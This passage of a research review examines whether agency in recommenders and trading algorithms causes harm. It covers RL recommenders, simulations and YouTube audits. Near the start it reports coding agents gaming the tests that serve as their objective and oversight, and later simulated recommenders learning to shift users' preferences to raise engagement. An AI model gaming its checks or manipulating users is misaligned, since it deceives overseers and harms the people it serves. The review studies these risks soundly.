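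None of these experiments measured harm to anyone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviewed two further studies of reward hacking and rated their evidence consistent but weak, partly because neither shows how readily the behavior would appear in realistic use.

### Oversight depends on agency

Thaman also ran a fairly clean test of oversight. With the same models and tasks, restricting file access and verifying each step cut the average shortcut rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent and barely changed the success rate. Outside a laboratory, changing a system's agency often changes its oversight as well.

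Adding an approval step lowers a system's agency by making its impact less direct, but it also strengthens oversight. An experiment that compares the system with and without that step therefore cannot show which of the two changes caused any difference in harm.

Speed causes a subtler problem, because the same oversight protects a firm much less when the program is faster. If a faulty trading program loses $1,000 a second and the staff need 60 seconds to notice and switch it off, the firm loses $60,000. A version that trades ten times as fast would lose $600,000 with the same staff and alarms.

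Whether the program or the oversight caused the extra $540,000 loss depends on what it means to hold oversight fixed. If it means keeping the same procedures, the faster program caused the extra loss. If it means keeping the same protection, the firm would have needed an alarm that stops the program within six seconds, and the loss would have stayed at $60,000. Holding the procedures fixed is easier because an investigator can look them up. Even then, the cause may be speed rather than agency, since a program that follows a fixed rule can be just as fast.

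Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell formalize the same dependence. In a second version of their model, the person can revise the objective at regular intervals, always including the attributes that matter most at that moment, and the machine is not allowed to waste resources. Each round is then guaranteed to leave the person better off, but only if the machine cannot change the world too much between revisions and leaves the person able to make the next one.

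The same tests can also serve as both the objective and the oversight. Zhao and colleagues point out that coding agents write more code than any developer can review, so automated tests become the only check on the work. Passing those tests is also the agent's objective. If the agent games them, the objective and the oversight both fail, and better tests would fix both.

### What would the same system with less agency be?

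Engineers can change a weight in a ranker from 5 to 1 and leave the rest alone, but they can't adjust agency on its own in the same way. Chan and colleagues compare a search engine with a literature-review system that chooses its own queries and acts without approval. If the system produced a worse review, either difference could be the reason.

To test whether agency caused a harm, researchers have to compare the algorithm with a stand-in, and each stand-in changes something besides agency. A chronological feed removes the engagement objective along with the learning system. A human trader is slower than a program, makes different mistakes and might never have attempted the trade. A program with a fixed rule can keep the objective and the speed, but it will probably be less capable, so a drop in harm might come from its doing everything worse, including the useful part of the job. Requiring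 approval for each of the learning system's actions preserves its capability but adds oversight.

Several imperfect stand-ins for the original system can together provide evidence that agency caused the harm. If the fixed rule, the human and the approved version all pursue the same objective and do less harm than the original, agency is the simplest explanation, because it is the one thing they all reduce. If the fixed rule does as much harm as the learning system, the learning system's freedom to find its own methods probably did not cause the harm.

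## How much agency do these systems have?

Nearly all recommenders and trading programs act without human approval, but few plan far ahead. The table rates five of them on the four characteristics that Chan and colleagues use to describe agency. Earlier sections described all five except the order router, which chooses the exchange for an order when several trade the same share. Knight Capital's loss in 2012 involved a router. The ratings are judgements about a typical system of each kind, and individual programs could score differently.

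| System | Underspecification | Directness of impact | Goal-directedness | Long-term planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised engagement ranker | Medium: engineers fix the scoring formula, but the model learns which posts draw reactions | High: nobody approves each feed | Medium: the model learns to predict engagement, and a sorting step then favours the highest predictions | Low: each score depends on the reaction expected now |
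| Recommender trained by reinforcement learning | High: engineers choose a reward, and training finds the recommendations that raise it | High: nobody approves each recommendation | High: training directly increases the reward | Medium: the reward covers hours or days, and occasionally months |
| Fixed-rule execution algorithm | Low: a rule sets the size and timing of every order | High: its orders move prices without anyone's approval | Low: it keeps to a schedule or a share of volume at almost any price | Low: each order depends on the clock or on recent volume |
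| High-frequency market maker | Medium: programmers choose the strategy, and the program sets its own prices from moment to moment | High: it trades too fast for approval | High: its owner built it to profit from the gap between buying and selling prices | Low: its offers depend on what it already holds, but only over seconds or minutes |
| Order router | Low: rules rank the exchanges, for instance by price | High: orders leave without approval | Medium: it seeks the best available price for each order | Low: it handles each order separately |

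All five systems score high on directness of impact, so directness can't explain why some do more harm than others. The recommender trained by reinforcement learning scores at least as high as the others on every characteristic, and the execution algorithm never scores higher than any of them. The order of the other three is less certain. The market maker ranks above the supervised ranker only because pursuing profit seems more goal-directed than sorting by predicted engagement.

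Someone could also object to the execution algorithm's low score for goal-directedness, because keeping sales at 10 percent of volume is a quantifiable target. Raising that score to medium would put the algorithm level with the router, but still below the other three. A textbook definition that Chan and colleagues quote also supports a low ranking. Under that definition, an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge rather than on its own observations and learning, and a fixed rule relies on its designer for nearly everything. The large selling program in the 2010 Flash Crash was this type of algorithm, so the best-known trading example in the argument about agency involves one of the least agentic systems in the table.

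### Predicting a click and maximising a sum of rewards

A supervised model learns from past examples that come with the right answer. For a click predictor, each example is an item that a user saw, and the answer is whether they clicked on it. Training adjusts the model to reduce a penalty, averaged over all the examples:

penalty = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if they did not, p is the model's predicted probability of a click, and ln is the natural logarithm. If the user did not click, a prediction of 0.1 gives a penalty of −ln(0.9), or about 0.11, while a prediction of 0.9 gives a penalty of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3. An accurate prediction keeps the penalty low whether or not the user clicks, so the formula does not favour clicks. The push towards engagement comes later, when the ranker sorts items by these predictions.

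Reinforcement learning trains the choice of item directly. It searches for a policy, a rule that gives the probability of recommending each item to a user with a particular history. The best policy has the highest value of

J(π) = E[r₀ + γ × r₁ + γ² × r₂ + …]

π is the policy and J(π) is its score. The reward from the first recommendation is r₀, from the second r₁, and so on until the end of the session or some other period. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. E is the average over users and the ways they might respond when the recommender follows the policy.

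For example, suppose the reward is the number of minutes watched. A user shown video A watches it for 10 minutes and leaves. A user shown video B watches it for 6 minutes, then watches two more videos for 6 minutes each. A system that maximises only the immediate reward recommends A. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, B is worth 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 = 16.26, so a system that maximises the discounted sum recommends B. If γ is 0.4, B is worth 6 + 2.4 + 0.96 = 9.36, so the same system recommends A.

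*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023) cites a news recommender with a discount factor of 0.4 and a product recommender with one of 0.9. With a factor as low as 0.4, a company can use reinforcement learning and still get very little long-term planning.

### What companies have published

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a system in use at YouTube. REINFORCE is a policy-gradient algorithm, which adjusts the policy step by step in the direction that raises the expected reward. For each video that a user clicked on, the system adds up the rewards from that user's activity over the following 4 to 10 hours, and it gives videos that the user ignored a reward of zero. It then makes each clicked video more likely to appear in similar circumstances, by an amount that depends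 on the video's total.

The training data are biased because they come from older recommenders, which showed some items more often than others. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old policy that shows the worst items most often. A new policy that learns from these records without correction favours the middle-ranked items, and by their formula it picks the best one only about 4.5 percent of the time. Their correction weights each example by the probability that the new policy would make that recommendation, divided by the probability that the old one would. In their simulation, the corrected policy learns to pick the best item every time.

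On YouTube, the correction nearly tripled the share of suggestions from outside the most frequently suggested videos. People watched 0.53 percent more videos, but their viewing time did not change significantly. A second correction, which accounts for YouTube showing several videos at once, raised viewing time by 0.85 percent. These tests compared one version of the reinforcement learner with another, so they don't show how much YouTube gained by moving away from click prediction. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the gains can't be added together, because each improved version became the control for the next. The reinforcement learner was also only one of many systems that proposed videos, and a separate model ranked the proposals.

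Another YouTube experiment did compare recommendations made with and without planning. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) introduced SlateQ, a method for recommending a slate, or list of items, rather than one item at a time. There are too many videos to estimate the long-term value of every possible list. As *Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2019) explains, SlateQ instead values each item separately, assuming that the user picks one item and that only this item affects what happens next.

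For three weeks, a small fraction of YouTube users received homepage recommendations from a ranker that estimated long-term engagement. The control group kept the production ranker, which estimated immediate engagement. Both rankers used the same neural network design and the same information about users, and the ranker's other predictions stayed in place. Sessions in the first group had significantly more engagement time, although Ie and colleagues show the increase only in a chart. It is unclear how far ahead the long-term estimates extended. Ie and colleagues write that they capped user histories at "N days" without giving N, whereas Maystre and colleagues understood the method to cover a single viewing session.

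This is close to the experiment proposed in the previous section, since it increased long-term planning and left most of the system unchanged. But it measured engagement, not harm. In one of their simulations, Ie and colleagues also measured the quality of the recommended items. The short-sighted ranker achieved 2.3 percent more engagement than random recommendations, and the rankers that planned achieved 4.1 to 4.8 percent more. The planners' items were also of higher average quality. Real users are much harder to model than simulated ones, but the result suggests that planning can improve a feed.

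*Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes a general platform that Facebook, now Meta, built for this kind of training. It reports that models trained on the platform significantly outperformed and replaced supervised systems at the company. Its examples, sending notifications and streaming video, are narrower jobs than ordering a feed. In a live test on push notifications, the reinforcement learner at first performed as well as the system it was meant to replace, then did better as it retrained each day on data from its own decisions.

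Horizon's engineers still choose what to reward by listing the metrics they care about and giving each one a weight, much as the engineers of a supervised ranker do with likes and comments. The platform also includes a tool for checking whether an action affects anything later. If the action has no later effects, there is nothing to plan, and a simpler method that estimates the return on each action is enough.

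The Spotify podcast recommender that Maystre and colleagues describe has the longest horizon in these accounts, at 60 days, and serves hundreds of millions of listeners. In one test, it led to an 81 percent increase in the listening time that Spotify attributed to recommendations among affected users. The figure is large partly because it covers only those users and that part of their listening. The improvement came from accounting for the fact that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to.

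Spotify's engineers achieved this long horizon by specifying more of the method. They assumed that recommendations help mainly by starting a habit of listening to a particular show, and split the problem into predicting how the listener will respond now, how that response will change their relationship with the show, and how much they will listen to it afterwards. In offline experiments, this structure cut the data needed by up to a factor of 120,000 compared with a generic reinforcement learner. Spotify's system plans further ahead than YouTube's but leaves less for training to discover, so the four characteristics do not always rise together.

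Spotify also studied podcast recommendation as a bandit problem in *Impatient Bandits* (2023). A bandit algorithm learns by trial and error which option earns the highest reward, but it treats each choice as separate instead of planning a sequence. The reward here is long-term engagement with a show, which becomes visible only gradually. Such a system would count as planning under the half of Chan and colleagues' definition that covers predictions over a long horizon, but not under the half that covers choices that depend on one another.

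### How common is this training now?

The people who build recommenders that optimise long-term outcomes still describe them as exceptions. In the July 2024 version of their paper, Maystre and colleagues say that companies "almost invariably" train recommendation algorithms on short-term metrics. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction*, write that recommenders typically optimise immediate feedback such as clicks. Both groups are proposing an alternative, so they have a reason to stress the faults of ordinary practice. Neither counts how many platforms use each method. Still, both groups work on large commercial systems, and their accounts agree two years apart.

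Matveev and colleagues, most of whom work at the Russian internet company VK, list several obstacles. Most users give very little feedback, it is unclear what to reward, and a new policy is hard to judge without trying it on real people. A system that learns while it is running also places heavy demands on infrastructure.

Generative recommenders have made reinforcement learning more prominent, but they do not necessarily plan further ahead. An ordinary retrieval model represents users and items as lists of numbers and finds the items that best match a user. A generative one produces an item's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model produces a sentence. According to Matveev and colleagues, the deployed generative systems OneRec and OxygenREC use reinforcement learning to make their output agree with a ranker's scores, not to optimise a long-term reward. A related system, OneRec-Think,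 adds a language model's reasoning, but its reinforcement learning mostly trains that reasoning to predict the user's next interaction. All three would rate lower on long-term planning than the 2018 YouTube system.

The system that Matveev and colleagues propose would rate higher. It recommends music and earns 1 point for a like plus up to 0.1 for the share of the track the user hears, with a discount factor of 0.9 over a listening session. It can also plan in a fairly literal sense, by simulating how the user might respond to several options and choosing the one with the highest predicted total. The researchers tested it only on recorded data and with a model of user feedback, so its advantage over ordinary prediction remains an estimate.

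### Would the system have acted differently?

The ratings depend on vague words such as "medium". *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) proposes a sharper test, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

One of their examples is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is in the right-hand square 90 percent of the time, so the mouse goes right. The mouse passes the test because if an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time and lets the mouse learn this, it goes left. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe fails because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

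A program that sells 10 percent of the shares traded in the previous minute isn't an agent by this definition. If others traded 50,000 shares, it sells 5,000. It would follow the same rule whether its sales had no effect on the price or each one lowered it by 1 percent.

The program's sales can still change. If they alarm other traders and volume doubles to 100,000 shares, the program sells 10,000 in the next minute. It is applying the same rule to a larger number, though this can look like a decision to sell harder into a falling market. Likewise, a market maker that cancels its offers whenever prices jump fails the test if the cancellation is a fixed reaction. It would pass if, for instance, it learned that cancelling no longer protected it from losses and began to react differently.

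Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned through reinforcement learning is generally not an agent once training has stopped, because it can no longer adapt to a change in what its actions do. They count the policy together with its training process as an agent, because training in a different world would have produced a different policy. They treat a thermostat the same way. If someone rewired a heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on in the cold, but designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat.

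A supervised ranker can also pass this test. Kenton and colleagues discuss a recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model fitted to past clicks. If people began to respond differently to its recommendations, the click records would change, and retraining on them would change the model's predictions and then the recommendations. By this test, a click predictor is an agent if its owner regularly retrains it, but even a reinforcement learner isn't one once its owner has frozen it. The test doesn't measure how far ahead either system plans, so it can't replace the ratings in the table.

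### Where does the agent end?

How much agency an investigator finds depends on what they count as part of the system. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method can classify the same variable differently depending on which other variables are included, and that the level of detail may affect whether it finds an agent at all. A commercial recommender has at least three plausible boundaries: the model as it is now, the model with its automatic retraining, or both together with the company that tests and adjusts them.

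The narrowest boundary, which includes only a fixed model, is hard to defend. Facebook retrained its notification models daily, and YouTube's system learned continuously from events less than a day old. We can therefore learn little about what such a system will do over a month from one fixed version of its model.

The company arguably belongs in the system too. Suppose it tries ten versions of a next-click ranker every quarter and keeps whichever retains the most subscribers. No version plans beyond the next click, yet after several years the surviving one will probably be good at retaining subscribers. The long-term planning would come from the company's experiments. Kenton and colleagues similarly observe that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

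It is unclear how strongly such experiments steer a recommender. Maystre and colleagues report that even large, lasting changes to recommendations often have effects too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in users' behaviour. Clicks and viewing time are much easier to measure, so companies' experiments may also select for short-term engagement.

Including the company would also make the claim about agency almost trivial, since companies obviously pursue goals and plan ahead. If the engineers who set the weights are part of the agent, a badly chosen objective becomes one of the agent's own decisions. The agent would also include the managers who should have been checking the system. Chan and colleagues avoid this by borrowing from principal-agent theory, which studies what happens when one party delegates work to another with different incentives and information. They treat people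 as the principal and the algorithm as the agent.

Their argument works best with the middle boundary, which treats the algorithm and its automatic retraining as the agent. An engineer who lowers the weight on comments then changes the agent's objective from outside, so investigators can study the effect of that choice separately from the effect of learning. The program that sells 10 percent of volume never retrains and fails the test under this boundary. If it does damage because nobody gave it a minimum price, the people who wrote the rule or approved its use are at fault.

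## Do recommenders change what users want in order to raise engagement?

A recommender can raise engagement by finding items that suit a user's tastes, or by changing those tastes so that the user becomes easier to engage. Of the harms that critics attribute to recommenders, changing users' tastes depends most clearly on agency. A system can learn to do this without an engineer specifying it, but training rewards it only if the objective counts what happens after the next click.

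### When does changing a user pay?

Suppose a recommender shows a user one post a day. A neutral post yields 1 unit of engagement. A provocative post yields only 0.8 units that day, but it leaves the user in a state that yields 2 units every day afterwards. A system that maximises engagement one day ahead chooses the neutral post. Over ten days, neutral posts yield 10 units, while showing a provocative post on the first day yields 0.8 + 9 × 2 = 18.8, so a system that plans ten days ahead chooses the provocative post.

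A system needs to plan only a short way ahead to favor provocation. Over two days, provocation already scores higher, 2.8 to 2. Over ten days, a system that discounts later days still provokes if its daily discount factor is above about 0.17. But the horizon has to include the day when the gains begin. YouTube's 2018 reinforcement learner had a horizon of only hours, so it would have missed a gain that began the next day.

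The same numbers could describe someone who finds their first jazz record difficult and then comes to love jazz. The system has an incentive to change the user, and whether that is harmful depends on the change. A system that considers only today's engagement can also change users, even though it has no incentive to do so. If the provocative post yielded 1.1 units today, that system would choose it too, and the user would end up in the same state. Evidence that a feed changed people therefore does not by itself show that planning was the reason.

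### What simulated recommenders learned to do

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that makes 30 recommendations to a user, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time, and earns a reward for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. They also built in a rule, loosely based on field research, that articles from the opposing side make partisans more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to a 75 percent chance.

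They trained the recommender by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation. They did not give it the rule about opposing articles. It learned to show left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of the session, which revealed their leaning. In the second quarter it mostly recommended right-wing articles, although users clicked on few of them. In the second half it recommended left-wing articles, which the users had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not get more clicks by changing centrists, so it showed them articles that matched their original tastes.

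Kasirzadeh and Evans define a recommender as exploiting user tampering if the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. The right-wing phase meets this definition, since in such a world those articles would only have lost clicks.

A much cruder program earned similar rewards. It recommended articles at random for the first ten and then stuck to the source with the best record so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it worrying that training repeatedly produced tampering when such an alternative was available. The similar rewards also suggest that a company might lose little engagement by giving up tampering, but the comparison doesn't show how much it would lose by leaving users alone, because the crude program's random articles polarize some users by chance.

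Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a recommender that plans ahead with a short-sighted one. They represented each simulated user's tastes as a direction on a circle, starting near 130 degrees. The simulated users gradually adopt tastes that they expect the available items to satisfy, following a theory from economics. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

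The table scores the items users chose by their tastes at the time, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. The first score is engagement.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Planner | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
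| Planner with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planner got 31 percent more engagement than the short-sighted system, with items that users would originally have found worthless. The short-sighted system pushed users in the same direction, though less far, so planning was not necessary for the shift in this simulation.

The third recommender still plans, but its objective also rewards items that suit the other two sets of tastes. It scored far better on initial tastes than the short-sighted system, so here improving the objective helped more than removing the planning. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the new objective, because Carroll and colleagues trained the third recommender on the same scores they used to judge it. Engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30 percent. They call this loss slight, but few companies would accept it willingly.

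Nobody can observe tastes directly on a real platform, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model on records of simulated users' choices and used it to predict how tastes would change under a recommender not yet deployed. A penalised planner trained inside this model did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users themselves. A later proposal, *Constructive Alignment* (2026), would limit how far and how fast a system may move a person's preferences away from a baseline path. Both approaches require someone to choose the baseline, and a random feed probably does not show how a person would have developed if left alone.

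### How a short-sighted system can behave like a planner

If planning makes matters worse, one safeguard is to train recommenders only on immediate results. This hides the incentive to provoke from the one-day system in the first example, which never learns about the 2 units a day. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this safeguard can fail even when nobody changes the reward.

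Their clearest demonstration is a game that a program plays against its own previous move. In each round it cooperates or defects, and it receives these rewards:

| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting now earns the program 0.5 more than cooperating, whatever it did last time. A program trained only on the current reward should therefore learn to defect, and ordinary training produced programs that did. But a program that always defects earns −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Like the provocative post, cooperating lowers the current reward and raises later reward.

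Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side. At regular intervals, it scores each copy on its latest round, replaces the worst fifth with duplicates of the best fifth, and varies settings such as the learning speed. A copy that has been cooperating scores about 0, and a copy that has been defecting scores about −0.5, so the method duplicates the cooperators. With large populations, the programs often ended up cooperating. Each copy still learns only from immediate rewards, so the planning comes from the selection among copies.

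Krueger and colleagues also ran Q-learning with a discount factor of zero and no population to select from. In three of five runs, the program still kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it mostly received a reward of −0.5 when it defected and 0 when it cooperated. Its estimate of the current move's value therefore included a benefit that came from the previous move.

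They also simulated a news site, where a small neural network predicted which article each user would click on. Seeing a type of article raised users' interest in it, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. The extra change appeared only among learners more than 60 percent accurate, which suggests that a learner needs some skill before selection can favor it for shifting its audience. Rotating the learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from changes it had caused, largely solved the problem in the game but not on the news site.

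A company selects among systems in a similar way when it keeps whichever ranker retains the most subscribers. If its tests last long enough for users' tastes to change, and the effects are large enough to detect, the company could end up choosing a ranker that changes tastes profitably, even though no one trained it to plan.

In all three papers, the researchers built simulated users who could change in ways that raise the measured score. Krueger and colleagues say they built their simulated news site so that such shifts occur, and Carroll and colleagues say they chose conditions in which a planner would act on its incentive to change users. The simulations show that training can find a way to raise the score by changing users if one exists, but they can't show that such a way exists with real people.

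### Have deployed recommenders done this?

Some live systems are rewarded for more than the next click. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest has deployed rewards for deeper sessions and for users who start using the site for things beyond their established interests. Engagement and retention improved in live tests. The second reward comes close to rewarding a change in what users want, although someone who used the site for cooking and starts saving gardening ideas is not obviously harmed.

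*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports part of the feedback loop in a large randomised experiment on a live platform. A temporary campaign, meant to serve a social good, changed what users engaged with. The recommender learned from this behaviour and rearranged their feeds, and the effect on engagement outlasted the campaign. The experiment shows that a recommender's learning can make a brief change in behaviour last, but not that a recommender will start such a change by itself, because people designed the campaign.

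Most of the research on deployed systems concerns YouTube. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She claimed that its recommendations lead people down a "rabbit hole" of ever more extreme videos. In 2019 YouTube changed its recommender to show fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. All three studies below use data collected after that change.

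Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans between July and December 2020, including the recommendations that YouTube showed them. They used experts' lists to identify extremist channels, such as those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, which try to legitimise discredited views by presenting them as marginalised. They then counted rabbit holes by adding one condition at a time:

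| Condition | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist channel | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The channel was of a more extreme type than the one they were watching | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| They did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| They did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

Just 0.6 percent of participants accounted for 80 percent of the time spent on extremist channels. Viewers of both kinds of channel often subscribed to them, and about half of the visits came from links outside YouTube. Hostility to women, measured in a 2018 survey, also predicted how much time people spent on these channels in 2020.

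This method records both what YouTube showed real people and what they chose, but it can miss gradual change. A recommendation doesn't count as a rabbit hole if the person already subscribes to a channel of that type, even if an earlier recommendation led them to subscribe. Movement from a mild channel to a harsher one of the same type doesn't count either. Chen, Nyhan and colleagues describe their figures as lower bounds and note that YouTube may have influenced susceptible people before 2019. Three percent of 250 million American users would be 7.5 million people, although following one such recommendation does not mean that someone has been radicalised.

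In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used bots to estimate what a person would have watched without recommendations, which browsing records can't show. The bots replayed the viewing histories of 125 real people. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the history. The other three followed rules: one always chose the top sidebar recommendation, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

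The bots that relied on recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the bot that copied the person, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. The viewing of the bots that relied on recommendations didn't become steadily more extreme. In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to the videos a moderate person had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

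Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender, if anything, moderates what people watch, and that individual preferences mostly explain their viewing. They acknowledge that they compressed months of viewing into two or three days and had histories only from desktop computers. A more basic limitation is that the study can't test whether recommendations change tastes, because bots have none. The study also uses a real person's history as a measure of their preferences, though that person may have used YouTube's recommendations for years. If those recommendations had already changed what the person wanted, the change would be counted as the person's own preference.

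To test whether recommendations change opinions, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran four experiments with almost 9,000 people on a site that resembled YouTube. In the first three, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage and then chose further videos from sets of four recommendations. Depending on the participant's group, either two or three of the four supported the same side as the video they had just watched.

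The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos was 12 percentage points lower than with balanced recommendations. The clearest changes in opinion came from one experiment on the minimum wage, where conservatives ended up 0.03 points more conservative on a scale from 0 to 1, and moderates who had started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 points more conservative. The choice of the first video did affect moderates' opinions, so a single session was enough to change them. In the fourth experiment, Liu and colleagues assigned some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos and again found no substantial effect of the kind critics predict.

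These experiments can detect an immediate effect of slanted recommendations, but the average session lasted only 23 minutes. They also used a fixed rule to slant the recommendations, whereas the simulated planners searched for whichever sequence made a user more profitable. Liu and colleagues therefore tested whether a one-sided selection persuades people, but not whether a system that learns from each person's reactions could persuade them more effectively.

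### Prior tastes or slow change?

The sceptical reading is that people mostly bring their tastes to YouTube, which supplies what they are looking for. This fits the concentration of extremist viewing among subscribers, the survey answers from 2018 and the bots that drifted towards the centre. Liu and colleagues also found that extreme videos in their data led to slightly more moderate recommendations. Some audits point the other way. Haroon and colleagues, whose work Liu and colleagues review, used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directs right-wing users to ideologically extreme videos, but they found only small increases in extremity along a chain of recommendations. The evidence is fairly strong that YouTube's recommender was not leading large numbers of people step by step to extreme videos after 2019.

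The usual objection to short studies is that they miss slow changes. The first three experiments by Liu and colleagues could reliably detect shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 points but would probably have missed a shift of 0.005. A hundred sessions with that smaller effect would move someone halfway along the scale if the shifts added up and didn't fade, but nobody knows whether they would. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite studies that followed real users for many months and found no average increase in radical viewing. One covered 2016 to 2019, so the later changes to the recommender cannot explain its whole result. An average can still hide a small group whose viewing became more extreme, but anyone who argues that slow change occurs has to argue that it occurs in such a group or over periods longer than anyone has studied.

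Recommenders might also change preferences that have nothing to do with politics. An engagement planner would favour any change that raised engagement, but all three YouTube studies measure partisan or extremist content, so they would not detect other kinds of change. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, users drifted towards tastes that made them predictable. *Constructive Alignment* gives the example of a feed of short, highly stimulating videos that gradually reduces a person's interest in longer ones.

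Outsiders can't see what a company trained its recommender to maximise, so the YouTube studies can test whether recommendations have an effect, but not whether planning for engagement produced it. When an audit finds no drift towards extreme videos, the system may have had no incentive to cause it, or it may have had the incentive but failed to act on it. If an audit did find drift, a short-sighted ranker could have caused it by accident, as in Carroll and colleagues' simulation.

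In a three-week YouTube trial, Ie and colleagues compared rankers with and without planning. A platform could test directly whether planning changes what users want by running a similar trial for a year and asking both groups about their interests and opinions before and after.

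## What happens when a feed is no longer ranked by an algorithm?

The usual replacement for an engagement ranker is a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. Researchers have tried this on Facebook, Instagram and X and found no change in affective polarization, or hostility to the other party, on any of them. If the ranker increases that hostility, removing it should reduce it or at least stop its growth. In the experiment on X, the algorithm did change some political opinions, but only among people who had not been using it before.

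### The 2020 election experiments

During the 2020 US presidential election, Meta let a team of academics change the Facebook and Instagram feeds of users who had agreed to take part. According to the Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a proposed study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published.

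Only one of the team's experiments removed the ranking algorithm altogether. Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and colleagues describe it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023). They gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months and left the others with the usual ranking. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Those with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both, but fewer uncivil posts on Facebook. Their affective polarization, positions on issues and political knowledge did not detectably change.

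In another three-month experiment with more than 20,000 Facebook users, Guess and colleagues kept the ranker but removed all reshares, which are posts that one user passes on from another. People without reshares saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news by the end. Reducing reshares did not change political attitudes either, according to the introduction to an interview with Guess in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*

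*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people become more extreme because they mostly hear from their own side. The experiment ran on 23,377 Facebook users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For about half of the users, the experiment pushed down everything from friends, groups and pages that shared the user's politics, including non-political posts. The ranker otherwise worked as before.

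| Share of posts seen | Usual feed | Fewer like-minded sources |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources on neither side | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| Uncivil posts | 3.15% | 2.81% |
| From sources that repeatedly post misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

Time spent on Facebook did not change significantly. People saw fewer posts from their own side but were more likely to react to each one, which partly made up for the change.

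Nyhan and colleagues found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarization, ideological extremity and belief in false claims about the election. They could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. If the gap between people's ratings of the two parties had a standard deviation of 30 degrees, 0.12 would be 3.6 degrees. Among the participants themselves, the smallest detectable change in affective polarization was 0.019 standard deviations, or about half a degree on the same assumption. None of 272 estimates for subgroups, such as liberals or people with little digital literacy, showed a significant effect.

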